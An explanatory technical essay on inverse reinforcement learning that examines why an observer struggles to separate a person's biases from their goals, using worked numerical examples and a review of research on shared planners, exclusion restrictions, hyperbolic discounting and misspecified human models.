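The flipped row uses f(r) = −r, which gives the negated decomposition. The flipped planner reverses the reward in the same way in every task, so sharing one planner across tasks does not exclude it. Shah and colleagues point out this sign flip, and it is why both of their algorithms needed a further assumption.

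The shifted row uses f(r) = r − c, where c is the same in every task. Each reward function leaves out c, and the planner adds it back. If c is something the person really wants, the planner has absorbed part of the reward. This is harder to exclude than the sign flip, because assuming that people are close to optimal rules out a planner that seeks the worst outcome, but not one with a modest pull toward cake.

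Even the randomness in someone's choices can be attributed to either the planner or the reward. Kang proves that two standard models give the same behavior. In the first, common in economics, people always choose what they want most, but what they want shifts from moment to moment in ways the observer can't see. In the second, common in IRL, the reward is stable and the choice itself is random. The proof covers any reward function and any transitions, so an observer can't tell the models apart by watching more tasks.

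This difference determines whether an assistant helps the runner by always serving cake. On an ordinary day, cake is worth 1 on average and salad 0. If the salads she chooses 27% of the time are slips, she averages 0.73 by choosing for herself, and the assistant raises this to 1. If she chooses salad because she wants it that day, she averages about 1.31 by choosing for herself, and the assistant lowers this to 1.

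### More tasks can make absorption worse

The shift has an unpleasant consequence, which a small made-up example can show. Someone faces n choices, each between a quiet option and a noisy one, such as train seats, hotel rooms and restaurants. Let yᵢ be the log-odds that she takes the quiet option in task i, and suppose that

yᵢ = rᵢ + b

where rᵢ is how much more she wants the quiet option in that task, and b is a bias toward quiet options that all the tasks share. There are n equations and n + 1 unknowns. Raising every reward by 0.3 and lowering the bias by 0.3 changes none of the predictions.

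To get an answer at all, the observer needs a prior. A natural one treats the rewards as independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. It gives the bias a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, on the view that biases are usually smaller than preferences. The best estimate of the bias is then

b̂ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / (n + 4)

where the 4 is 1/0.25. Now suppose that every yᵢ is 1.

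| Tasks | Estimated bias | Standard deviation of the estimate | Reward left in each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 96 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If the person likes quiet and has no bias, the observer's estimate is mostly right after one task but almost entirely wrong after 96. The observer also becomes more confident as the tasks accumulate, and after 96 its estimate of the bias is nearly ten standard deviations from the true value of 0. An assistant that trusted this estimate would put her in a very noisy room to save a few dollars.

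The cause is the assumption that her rewards are independent. Under that prior, 96 separate likings for quiet would be 96 coincidences, but a single bias explains them all. With one task, the explanation that puts everything in the reward has about 4.5 times the prior density of the one that puts everything in the bias. The densities are equal at four tasks, and at 96 the bias explanation's density is higher by a factor of about 10²⁰.

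The example also assumes that the observer knows the log-odds exactly, that the person is equally reliable in every task, and that the bias never varies. Relaxing these assumptions would change the numbers, but the independence assumption is the serious problem. It describes people poorly, because they want quiet, safety, health and sleep in most of what they do.

The observer can drop it by giving the rewards a common part, with its own variance v. With enough tasks, the data then fix the sum of the common part and the bias, and the estimate assigns the bias a share of

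0.25 / (0.25 + v)

This is half if v is 0.25 and a fifth if v is 1, and further tasks don't change it. The better prior does keep the observer from becoming falsely confident. With v = 1, the standard deviation of the bias never falls below 0.45, its value after a single task under the first prior.

Simulations can easily fail to show this problem. Shah and colleagues placed rewards at random in each grid, so their simulated people had no preferences that persisted across grids for a shared planner to absorb.

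Sharing one planner across tasks lets the observer compare a person's preferences between tasks, because a constant bias cancels out. If her log-odds of choosing the quiet option are 1.5 for hotels and 0.5 for restaurants, her preference for quiet is stronger by 1 in hotels, whatever the bias is. An assistant that can make only one quiet booking can therefore choose the hotel. But the observer still can't tell whether she wants a quiet restaurant at all. With no bias, she prefers a quiet restaurant by 0.5, and with a bias of 1 toward quiet, she prefers a noisy one by 0.5.

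### When do more environments help?

Several papers prove that observing behavior in more environments can identify the reward function. Each assumes that the observer already knows all or nearly all of the planner, so these results don't contradict the example.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an observer who can change which states an agent's actions lead to. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other, which halves the candidates for the best state in each round. The same procedure finds the worst state. With 100 states, each search takes about seven rounds. In every other state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying put and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a 70% chance of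 the best state, the current state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

The number of environments this takes grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision the observer wants. The observer learns the whole reward function except for its unit and zero point.

This approach relies on the agent choosing optimally in every environment, with the same reward function throughout. Suppose a state is worth 0.5, but the person overestimates the risk of the bad outcome and reads a 30% chance of it as 50%. That person will be indifferent between the state and a gamble that really has a 70% chance of the best state, so the observer will record 0.7. If someone always picked the worse option, the observer would infer the exact reverse of the true reward function, and none of the answers would look odd.

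Amin and Singh also give an example with mazes, which doesn't need gambles. An agent always heads for square x, and the observer can't tell whether another square, y, is worth anything to it. By adding walls, the observer finds that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. This shows how y compares with x if the observer knows how heavily the agent discounts delay. An agent more shortsighted than the observer assumes will go to y even when y is nearly worthless to it.

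Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, dealt with an agent that follows the Boltzmann rule. They show that the reward functions compatible with its policy in one environment are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where λ is 1/β and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. This is the shaping ambiguity again, with one free number per state. A second environment has its own policy and its own v, but the reward function has to be the same, so the observer can set the two right-hand sides equal. That gives one equation for every state and action. With three states and two actions, there are six equations for six unknown values of v.

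If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to an added constant. For example, the commuter's inferred reward function might contain a fictitious bonus of 9 for setting out for the office. Observing the commuter during a rail strike would show whether the bonus is real, since someone who enjoyed setting out would still go to the station. Different discount factors can serve the same purpose as different transitions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when shaping the reward by one non-constant function in the first environment and by another in the second can produce the same reward function.

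Here the observer must know that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, and must also know β and the discount factors. Suppose instead that the agent feels a constant pull c toward certain actions in both environments. It then behaves exactly like an unbiased agent whose reward function is r + c, so the equations give r + c as the unique solution, with the bias included in the reward.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into a computable test, based on the rank of a matrix built from the transitions and discount factors. Environments with 18 states, five actions and randomly generated transitions passed the test in all 100 trials. So environments that differ at random are usually different enough to meet the condition.

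They also found that if some part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, like the weather, the observer can never learn how much people like it, no matter how many experts it observes. This is because adding 5 to the reward for every sunny day changes nobody's behavior. The gap is mostly harmless if the assistant can't control the weather either. In a simulated grid with wind, four experts under different wind patterns were enough to infer rewards that produced the right policy under new patterns, even though the rewards remained ambiguous.

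Rolland and colleagues make the same assumption about the planner as Cao and colleagues, and concede that people do not follow this idealized model. Their results extend to a broader family of random choice rules, but they leave open whether that family describes real behavior better.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the problem of an unknown planner. Its experts share a reward function but discount the future at different rates, which the observer doesn't know. Yao, Pan and colleagues searched over possible discount factors in steps of 0.01. With two experts in their simplest domain, every pair of discount factors they tried was compatible with the behavior, and each pair implied a unique reward function. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three experts, in each of the three domains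 they tested, only the true discount factors fitted the behavior.

Joint inference succeeds here because the observer has to learn so little about each planner. Each additional expert adds only one unknown number but a whole new policy that the answer has to fit. No discount factor between 0 and 1 can make an expert seek out bad outcomes or lean toward quiet hotels. Relabeling requires a planner D′ that the observer is willing to consider, and a model with one adjustable number allows almost no such planners.

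The two-expert result also shows that finding a unique reward function doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Someone who had assumed the wrong pair of discount factors would have found exactly one reward function that explained everything, and might have taken this as a sign that it was correct.

### Do people plan the same way in different tasks?

Shah and colleagues call the shared planner a strong assumption. They think it is reasonable for variations of a single task, but expect people to have different biases in different tasks because they may use rules of thumb specific to each one. They did not measure this. Their simulated people kept the same bias in every grid, and the other experiments in this line of work also used simulated agents, so the successes are not evidence that real people plan the same way across tasks.

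There is little evidence from people. A model of the Lunar Lander players' errors carried over to new players and new landing sites, but only within one game. That doesn't show whether someone who misjudges a spacecraft's speed also misjudges deadlines, yet an observer who uses one planner for both flying and scheduling has to assume so.

If biases vary between tasks, a shared planner also leads to the opposite mistake. Imagine 96 choices between a cautious and a risky option. The person is indifferent in 95 of them. In the other, she overestimates how often washing machines break, so her log-odds of buying an extended warranty are 2. With the prior from the earlier example, the estimated bias is 2/100 = 0.02, and the observer attributes the remaining 1.98 to her wanting the warranty, so the assistant will keep buying her warranties.

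A planner shared across tasks tends to treat behavior that recurs in every task as bias and behavior specific to one task as reward, whether or not the person is making a mistake. This works if the person makes the same errors in every task but wants different things in each. It is at least as plausible that a person wants the same few things everywhere and makes mistakes specific to certain tasks, in which case the approach fails.

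Choosing the tasks more carefully doesn't avoid this problem. If the tasks are very similar, such as a hundred drives to work, the person probably plans the same way each time but also has much the same goals, which the planner can absorb. If the tasks range from driving to dating to filing taxes, both the person's goals and their rules of thumb for planning vary more.

### Sharing across people instead

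An observer could instead fit one planner to many people doing the same task. The algebra is the same, with yᵢ now standing for person i. If 96 people all prefer the quiet room by 1, the estimate again attributes 0.96 of that preference to bias. This may be worse than sharing a planner across one person's tasks, since nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, stay warm and keep their children safe. The most widely held human goals would be the most likely to be counted as bias, and differences between people's biases would look like differences in taste.

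Yao and colleagues instead share the reward function and let the planners differ, which reverses the error. In one of their motivating examples, intensive care doctors differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. Yao and colleagues interpret a faster approach as a shorter planning horizon. But a doctor who moves quickly might put more weight on the patient's comfort, and the model would record that goal as shortsightedness. Any misjudgment common to all the doctors would go into the shared reward function.

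Observing many people in many tasks does better than either. Suppose the log-odds for person j in task i are

yᵢⱼ = rᵢ + bⱼ

so that everyone wants the same thing in a given task, and each person has the same bias in every task. Ten people and ten tasks give 100 observations and only 20 unknowns. The observer can check the model, because if someone's bias changed from task to task, the 100 numbers would usually fail to fit. Yet the data still determine only 19 of the 20 unknowns. Adding 1 to every reward and subtracting 1 from every bias leaves all 100 predictions unchanged.

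One task with a known reward supplies the missing number. Suppose the tenth task is a choice between two identical pots of yogurt. The reward difference is 0, so each person's log-odds of choosing one pot over the other equal that person's bias. Subtracting this bias from the person's log-odds in the other nine tasks gives the reward differences for those tasks. Sharing a planner can't replace calibration, but in this case it reduces the number of known rewards needed to one, as long as each person's bias is the same in all ten tasks.

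## Do priors and limits on the bias model solve the problem?

An observer who has no task with a known reward can still restrict which planners to consider. The observer can favor planners that are close to optimal, for example by penalizing distance from a perfect planner. They can also list a few named biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, and estimate one or two numbers for each. Or they can let a neural network learn the biases but limit its *capacity*, meaning how complicated a function it can represent.

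### What does each restriction exclude?

| Restriction | Wrong decompositions it excludes | Wrong decompositions it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pull toward optimality | Planners that ignore the reward or seek the worst outcome | The greedy pair, in which every mistake is a goal; planners with a modest pull toward something the person wants |
| Named biases with few parameters | Memorized behavior, reversed rewards, and any pull that isn't on the list | Goals that look like a listed bias; unlisted biases recorded as goals |
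| Limited capacity | Planners that memorize behavior across many different situations | Reversed rewards; simple goals stored in the planner |

A pull toward optimality keeps goals out of the planner, but it does so by moving mistakes into the reward. The greedy pair is the extreme case. In the cake example, the reward and the bias have to add up to 1.0. Suppose the learner picks the pair that minimizes

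λ × bias² + μ × reward²

The bias then gets a share of μ / (λ + μ), where λ is the penalty on the bias and μ is the penalty on the reward, so the split depends only on the penalties the designer chose. If the learner penalizes only the bias, the bias gets no share and the learner treats every error as a goal. The bias gets half if the penalties are equal, and a tenth if its penalty is nine times heavier.

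If the bias model's capacity is limited, it may have room for the goal but not for the bias. "Prefer sweet food" or "avoid pain" takes very few parameters to encode, while a bias like anchoring, which varies with the product and the person, may take many. A capacity limit also doesn't prevent the model from reversing every reward, since that takes only a minus sign. Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity prior fails in the same way on a larger scale.

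Limiting the bias model to specific, named biases rules out the most alternative explanations of a person's behavior. A planner whose only adjustable number is a discount rate can't reverse the person's preferences or represent a liking for cake as a bias. Sometimes this limit even lets researchers identify a bias from choices alone.

### Money now or more money tomorrow

Suppose a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Under hyperbolic discounting, an amount A that arrives after D days is worth

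A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how steeply the person discounts. The choice of $100 now requires 100 > 110 / (1 + k), so k must be above 0.1 per day. The choice about next month requires

110 / (1 + 31k) > 100 / (1 + 30k)

which simplifies to 10 + 200k > 0 and holds for any k that isn't negative. With k = 0.2, for example, the $110 is worth only $91.67 if it comes tomorrow. The two later payments are worth $14.29 and $15.28, so the larger one wins.

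No constant discount rate can produce both choices. If each day of delay multiplies value by γ, taking the $100 now requires γ to be below 100/110, or about 0.909, and waiting for the $110 next month requires γ to be above that value.

But this works only if the reward depends solely on the amount of money. Suppose collecting the money later means a second trip to the office, which the person would pay $15 to avoid. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $95, so the person takes $100 now. Both of next month's payments require the trip, so they are worth $85 and $95, and the person waits for the larger one. This person doesn't discount at all and makes no mistake. An assistant that diagnosed hyperbolic discounting and locked the money away overnight would cost them $5.

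The observer can separate these two explanations by asking about other delays. With k = 0.2, the person would need $120 tomorrow to give up $100 today, $116.67 in two days to give up $100 tomorrow, and $114.29 in three days to give up $100 in two. If the trip is the reason, they would need $115 to give up $100 today, but anything over $100 would be enough for the later delays.

However, more questions can't settle the matter if the reward may depend on delay in any way. A person could like money less the longer they have to wait for it, with a reward of exactly A / (1 + kD) and no bias, and they would give the same answers as a hyperbolic discounter. The observer has to assume that getting money immediately is not itself a goal, or at least limit what form that goal can take.

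### Do the results agree with human judgment?

Evans and colleagues, who simulated the diner choosing between donuts and a vegetarian cafe, used a planner with a short list of biases. Five things could vary: the diner's beliefs about which places are open, the value of each restaurant, how steeply the diner discounts, the amount of random noise, and whether the diner is a naive discounter, a sophisticated one or not a discounter. Each restaurant has an immediate value on arrival and a delayed value one step later, so a donut can be tempting and still be worth less in total.

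Their prior treats these quantities as independent and spreads probability evenly over a bounded range for each. The choice of ranges affects the conclusions, even though the prior seems neutral. Suppose an explanation based on temptation fits some behavior only when k lies between 0.5 and 1. If the prior allows k to range from 0 to 2, a quarter of its probability falls in that interval. If it allows k to range from 0 to 10, only a twentieth does, which makes the explanation five times less probable although the behavior is the same.

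Evans and colleagues compared their model's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw two episodes that suggested the diner preferred the vegetarian cafe. They then saw the diner either end up at a donut shop on the way to the cafe or take a long detour around the shop. The judges rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation when the diner ended up at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour.

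In another experiment, 71 people saw similar paths without the earlier episodes and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences now ranked above temptation. For example, one judge suggested that the diner had headed for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. The model and the judges agreed on which three of the four types of explanation were most plausible. The difference between the two experiments supports the case for outside information about goals, because people interpreted much the same behavior differently when they had reason to think they knew what the diner wanted.

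The comparison on preferences is weaker. Fifty people saw the three episodes in which the diner went to a donut shop twice and the cafe once, and 54% of their judgments favored the cafe. This is close to the model's probability of 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The result still counts against the rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since an observer who followed it would always say donuts.

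Agreement with human judges shows that the model's normative assumptions resemble those of the people asked, not that the model is right about the diner. The important assumption here is that a preference means the undiscounted total, so someone who sincerely cares more about pleasure now than about health later counts as biased. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard of evaluation as a priority for future work.

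### Inferring how far people think ahead

People also make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer this limit from behavior. They model it as a hidden *inference budget*, the number of steps for which a person runs a planning procedure before acting. If the procedure improves its answer step by step, a run with the largest budget also produces the answer for every smaller one, so testing many budgets takes no longer than testing the largest.

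They illustrate the idea with an agent in a maze. It walks to a blue star when that is the only one, and to an orange star when both are easy to find. When the orange star takes a harder search to find, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best path to the orange star is no longer than before. A perfect planner that cares only about the stars would not do this. A Boltzmann planner would not do it systematically, because its choices depend on the true value of each action, not on how hard that value is to work out. A planner with limited computation does it naturally.

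As with the trip to the office, though, a different reward can explain the choice without the bias. If the agent dislikes hard thinking, it may have been right to choose the blue star. An assistant that showed the agent the way to the orange star would help in either case, but one that made the agent keep searching would help only if the budget were the problem.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, in mazes whose five exits had unknown rewards. They recovered the budgets almost perfectly. Their model predicted 44% of actions in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for one that assumed every agent had a budget of 20 steps. They suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from the inferred rewards. If so, the inferred rewards were substantially wrong even though the planning model was correct and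 had only one unknown number, the budget. But the simulated agents chose partly at random, so even a model with the right rewards would have missed some actions.

The next test used human data from a game in which a speaker describes one of three colors and a listener has to pick it out. A literal speaker uses the color's ordinary name, while a more strategic speaker considers how the listener will interpret that name given the other two colors. The model inferred that the weakest players were entirely literal and that stronger players mixed both styles. But the choice of planner made almost no difference to predictive accuracy. All six versions identified the speaker's color between 82.7% and 84.0% of the time, and a purely literal model scored 83.3%. The evidence for the inferred budgets is that they rise with the players' success, which was not used to fit the model.

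In chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wants to win, trained a network on about 6 million moves to judge positions, and then fitted the budgets. They therefore did not learn the reward and the budget together. The inferred budgets rose with the players' strength, their opponents' strength and the time available per move. This is good evidence that budgets measure something real about planning, but it comes from a game in which the observer already knows the goal.

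### Exclusion restrictions

Economists have studied how to tell impatience apart from other preferences when both are unknown. The anchor-action method, which Kang traces to a 2002 theorem by Magnac and Thesmar, can't do this because it takes the discount factor as known. The proof works for any discount factor between 0 and 1, so an analyst who enters 0.5 and one who enters 0.95 will each get a reward function that fits the behavior perfectly.

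An *exclusion restriction* adds the missing information. It is an assumption that some circumstance changes what will happen later but not how much the person likes an action now. Suppose workers decide whether to take an unpleasant course that leads to a raise next year. Other choices have shown that the raise is worth 2 in the north and 4 in the south. If the unpleasantness of the course is c, then

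log-odds of taking the course = −c + γ × value of the raise

The analyst doesn't know c but assumes it is the same in both regions. If 45% of workers take the course in the north and 83% in the south, the log-odds are −0.2 and 1.6. The difference of 1.8 comes from an extra 2 of future value, so γ = 0.9 and c = 2.

This requires less knowledge than calibration, because the analyst has to know only that two rewards are equal, not what they are. But the estimates depend heavily on that equality. Suppose the southern course has a better teacher, which makes it less unpleasant by 0.6. The same percentages then imply that γ is 0.6. An analyst who didn't know about the difference would overestimate both the workers' patience and their dislike of the course, and the model would still fit the data perfectly.

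Even a correct restriction may not give a single answer. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that each exclusion restriction leads to an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation has a finite number of solutions, but there can be more than one. For example, suppose the course brings an extra benefit of 5 next year in one region, but an extra cost of 4 the year after. If the log-odds are 1.5 higher there, then

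5γ − 4γ² = 1.5

and both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.75 solve it. Workers who care more about the future also care more about the delayed cost, so patient and impatient workers can respond alike.

A common model of present bias multiplies all future rewards by an extra factor, κ, on top of the ordinary discount γ for each period. With κ = 0.8 and γ = 1, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, which is worth $88 to them, but waits for the $110 when both payments are delayed by a month. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that finding both factors requires at least two exclusion restrictions. With three periods, a restriction in the second period identifies only the product κγ, because one future period remains. A restriction in the first period gives a second equation. In a simple case where κγ is 0.72 and a reward two periods away gets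 a weight of κγ² = 0.648, γ is 0.9 and κ is 0.8.

Fang and Wang (2009), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, used this kind of model to study why many women don't get mammograms. In an early draft, they reported preliminary evidence that the women were present-biased and did not fully foresee their own bias. An exclusion restriction could fail here if an analyst assumed that a family history of breast cancer raises the future benefit of screening without changing what the appointment is like. A woman whose mother died of the disease may dread the result more, and the analyst could then mistake her dread for present bias.

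The theory behind their approach has also been challenged. The published version of Fang and Wang's paper (2015) included a proposition that exclusion restrictions "generically" identify the model, which would normally mean in all but exceptional cases. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the paper's definition of generic identification was so loose that a model could satisfy it without being identified anywhere. They also found the proof incorrect and incomplete, and concluded that the proposition has no implications for identification, which leaves open whether present bias can be identified. They list nine other papers that cite Fang and Wang on identification.

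*Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting Using a Terminating Action* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) uses an action that ends the decision problem to obtain results both for people who foresee their present bias and for people who don't. The method doesn't require fixing the reward of an anchor action, but it does assume that the immediate reward of each action stays the same over time. An unbiased worker who grows tired of a job would violate that assumption.

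### Knowing the bias may not be enough

Even if an observer knows exactly how a person discounts the future, the person's behavior generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy when the discount rate isn't constant. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

They give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after exercising is 30. Going home has a reward of 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person tends to join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person tends to go home.

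A second reward function, constructed here for comparison, shows how the observer can go wrong. The comparison assumes that the person is naive and expects to follow whatever plan looks best now.

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefit afterwards | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate's example | −1 | −16 | 30 | Join and exercise |
| Alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 | Join and go home |

Under the alternative reward function, the person likes owning a membership and gets nothing out of exercise. Joining is again worth 1 and exercising is again worth −1 at the gym, so a Boltzmann-rational person would join and exercise with the same probabilities under either reward function. But an assistant would help by leaving the person alone under this one and by pushing them to exercise under the other.

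With a constant discount rate, the only remaining ambiguity would come from reward shaping, which does not change the best plan. Hyperbolic discounting leaves ambiguity that can change it. The bias model does not rule out either reward function here because it is correct under both.

A small amount of knowledge about the reward can fix this case. If the observer knows that buying a membership has a reward of −1, they can use the two observed values to calculate the −16 for exercise and the 30 for its benefit. The proof by Skalse and Abate therefore doesn't rule out helping people with time-inconsistent preferences, but it means an accurate model of their discounting can't replace information about what they want.

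### Restricting the reward instead

The observer could also put the prior on the reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study people whose rewards may change over time, which adds a free number for every state at every moment. Among all the reward functions that reproduce the behavior, they look for the one that changes least often. Their algorithm works backward from the end, keeping each reward for as long as that reward can explain the behavior before starting a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. They also consider a prior that favors rewards that combine as few underlying features as possible.

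These priors exclude a common bad explanation, in which the person's goals change every day to match whatever they did. If someone has log-odds of 1 for cake throughout January and −1 throughout February, the method finds one change of taste instead of 59 unrelated ones.

But Shehab and colleagues assume that the person follows the Boltzmann rule, so they don't need to separate goals from systematic biases. If the observer also had to learn the planner, this kind of prior wouldn't separate goals from biases. Reversing the sign of every reward leaves the number of changes and features the same. A steady pull toward cake can go into either the reward or the planner without adding a change, and a temptation that lasts for years looks like a stable preference, which the prior favors.

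### How much freedom should the bias model have?

Shah and colleagues (2019) concluded that systems need a middle ground between purely learned planners and hand-written biases. One natural design starts with a structured planner, such as the Boltzmann rule, and adds a learned correction for whatever the planner misses. The designer then has to decide how much the correction may learn.

Suppose a shopper's log-odds of buying a sweet snack are 1.5 at eye level and 1.0 on the bottom shelf, and their log-odds of buying a plain snack are 0.5 at eye level and 0 on the bottom shelf. The correction may use some features of the product, and the reward accounts for whatever remains.

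| Features the correction may use | What the shopper appears to want |
|---|---|
| None | Sweet food (1.0) and eye-level products (0.5) |
| Shelf height | Sweet food (1.0) |
| Sweetness | Eye-level products (0.5) |
| Both | Nothing |

All four versions fit the purchases perfectly. Without a correction, any mistake the shopper makes becomes part of the reward. If the correction can use all the available information, the shopper's goals all end up in the planner instead of the reward.

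The right answer probably lies in between, but the amount of capacity doesn't determine it. If the shopper likes sweets and grabs whatever is in front of them, the correction should use shelf height. If they are trying to give up sugar and have a bad back, it should use sweetness. These two corrections have the same number of parameters but give opposite accounts of the same person. The designer therefore has to use knowledge about people to decide which features the correction can use.

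### Can data set the limit?

Machine learning researchers usually choose a model's capacity by testing its predictions on new data. This can keep the model from memorizing noise, but it can't show whether the model has absorbed a goal. In Shah and colleagues' study, the method that predicted best inferred nearly useless rewards, and in the color game, planners with different budgets predicted about equally well. In the snack example, every row of the table would give the same predictions for the next purchase.

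A better rule is to restrict the reward and then use the smallest correction that fits. Suppose the designer assumes that the shopper doesn't care about shelf height for its own sake. Then the versions with no correction and with a correction for sweetness alone can no longer fit, because neither can explain the effect of the shelf. The smallest correction that still fits uses shelf height, and the method recovers the liking for sweets. The data select the capacity here only because the designer has already ruled out one possible goal. If the shopper does care about shelf height, perhaps because of a bad back, the rule will give the wrong answer with high confidence.

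The observer can partly test such assumptions when there are more restrictions than unknowns. Suppose the training course example has a third region, where the raise is worth 6. The model predicts log-odds of 3.4 there, so an observed value of 2.5 would show that something is wrong. But some errors would pass this test. If the course becomes more pleasant by 0.3 for each extra unit of the raise, perhaps because richer employers hire better teachers, the log-odds in all three regions will match the model's predictions even though the true γ is 0.6.

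The most direct rule uses tasks with known rewards. The observer can fit corrections of different sizes on some of these tasks and keep the one that best recovers the rewards in the rest. Shah and colleagues also suggested learning a prior over planners from many examples, a form of *meta-learning*, so that the allowed biases would come from data instead of a designer's list. That could work well if the rewards in the examples are known. If the examples contain only behavior, each one has the same ambiguity between bias and reward, and the learned prior will depend on how the system happened to resolve it.

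When no rewards are known, the observer can at least compare the conclusions from several limits. In the snack example, offering the sweet snack at eye level is as good as any other choice under all four rows, so an assistant could do that without deciding which row is right. However, this agreement depends on the rule that the bias never exceeds the effect it explains. Without that rule, the pull toward sweets could be 2.0. The shopper's reward for sweet food would then be −1.0, and an assistant trying to help would offer the plain snack instead.

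## How wrong is the inferred reward when the bias model is slightly wrong?

Calibration, shared planners and restrictions on the bias model all leave some error in the planner. In the cake example, this error causes an equal error in the inferred reward. If this were true in general, a slightly wrong bias model would always give a slightly wrong reward function, and any improvement to the model would be worth making.

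A slightly wrong bias model can produce a very wrong inferred reward, partly because a small error about behavior can correspond to a large error about reward. Suppose the observer is wrong by 0.9 percentage points about how often someone takes the better of two options. Going from 50% to 50.9% changes the log-odds by 0.04, but going from 99% to 99.9% changes them by 2.3.

### A small error that ruins the inference

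In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the model is exactly right. The reward function depends on a parameter θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under the assumed model.

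When actions are continuous, a small divergence between the bias model and the person's actual behavior provably does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there can be a person who stays within the limit in every state and under every reward function, but whose reward parameters θ the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

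In a version of their example, a person sets a slider between 0 and 1. Low settings give the most reward if θ is near 0, and high settings do if it is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but the person is a billion times more likely than the observer's model predicts to land in a tiny window around 0.99. If the window is a trillionth of the slider wide, they land there only about six times in 10,000, so the model is almost exactly right about them overall. But the observer sees only one setting, which happens to be 0.99, and wrongly infers that θ is near 1.

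Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the construction puts the quirk exactly where the observer happened to look. A few thousand more settings from the same person would tend toward the low end and correct the mistake.

### When a small model error stays small

They also prove a reassuring result under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Then, on average over datasets,

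(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits, at their true reward.

With unlimited data, the assumed model at the true θ fits the behavior worse than the true model does, and the gap in expected log-likelihood is exactly the KL divergence between them. No model fits better than the true one, so the inferred θ can fit better than the true θ by at most this divergence. Because the expected log-likelihood has curvature of at least c in θ, a θ at distance x from the inferred one fits worse by at least cx²/2. If x is the distance from the inferred θ to the true θ, cx²/2 is therefore at most the KL divergence.

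Suppose the person who takes cake 73% of the time has a reward difference of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5, and the observer assumes no bias. At the true reward difference, the observer's model predicts 62% instead of 73%, a divergence of 0.026. If the reward difference must lie between −2 and 2, c is 0.105, so the error is at most 0.71. The observer infers a reward difference of 1.0, so the actual error is 0.5.

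The observer can't calculate this bound, though, because the divergence depends on the true reward. At the inferred reward, the model predicts 73% exactly and appears to have no error. A planner that has absorbed a goal looks equally good. So the bound supports work on better models of people, but an observer can't use it to determine whether a particular model is good enough.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two biases, false beliefs about how actions work and short-sightedness. Both bounds grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but the multiplier can be enormous. For false beliefs it is

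2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)²

With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, as in the paper's gridworlds, this factor is 75,000. For an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities, the bound then allows a divergence of 750, which is too large to rule anything out. The evidence for optimism therefore comes mainly from the paper's experiments.

In three 8×4 gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or settle for a closer waypoint worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping on each move. The observer had to infer the goal's value. As the person became more overconfident or short-sighted, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the person's behavior and the observer's model of it. The same happened in Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the landing pad's location from 10,000 observations of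 players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning the game.

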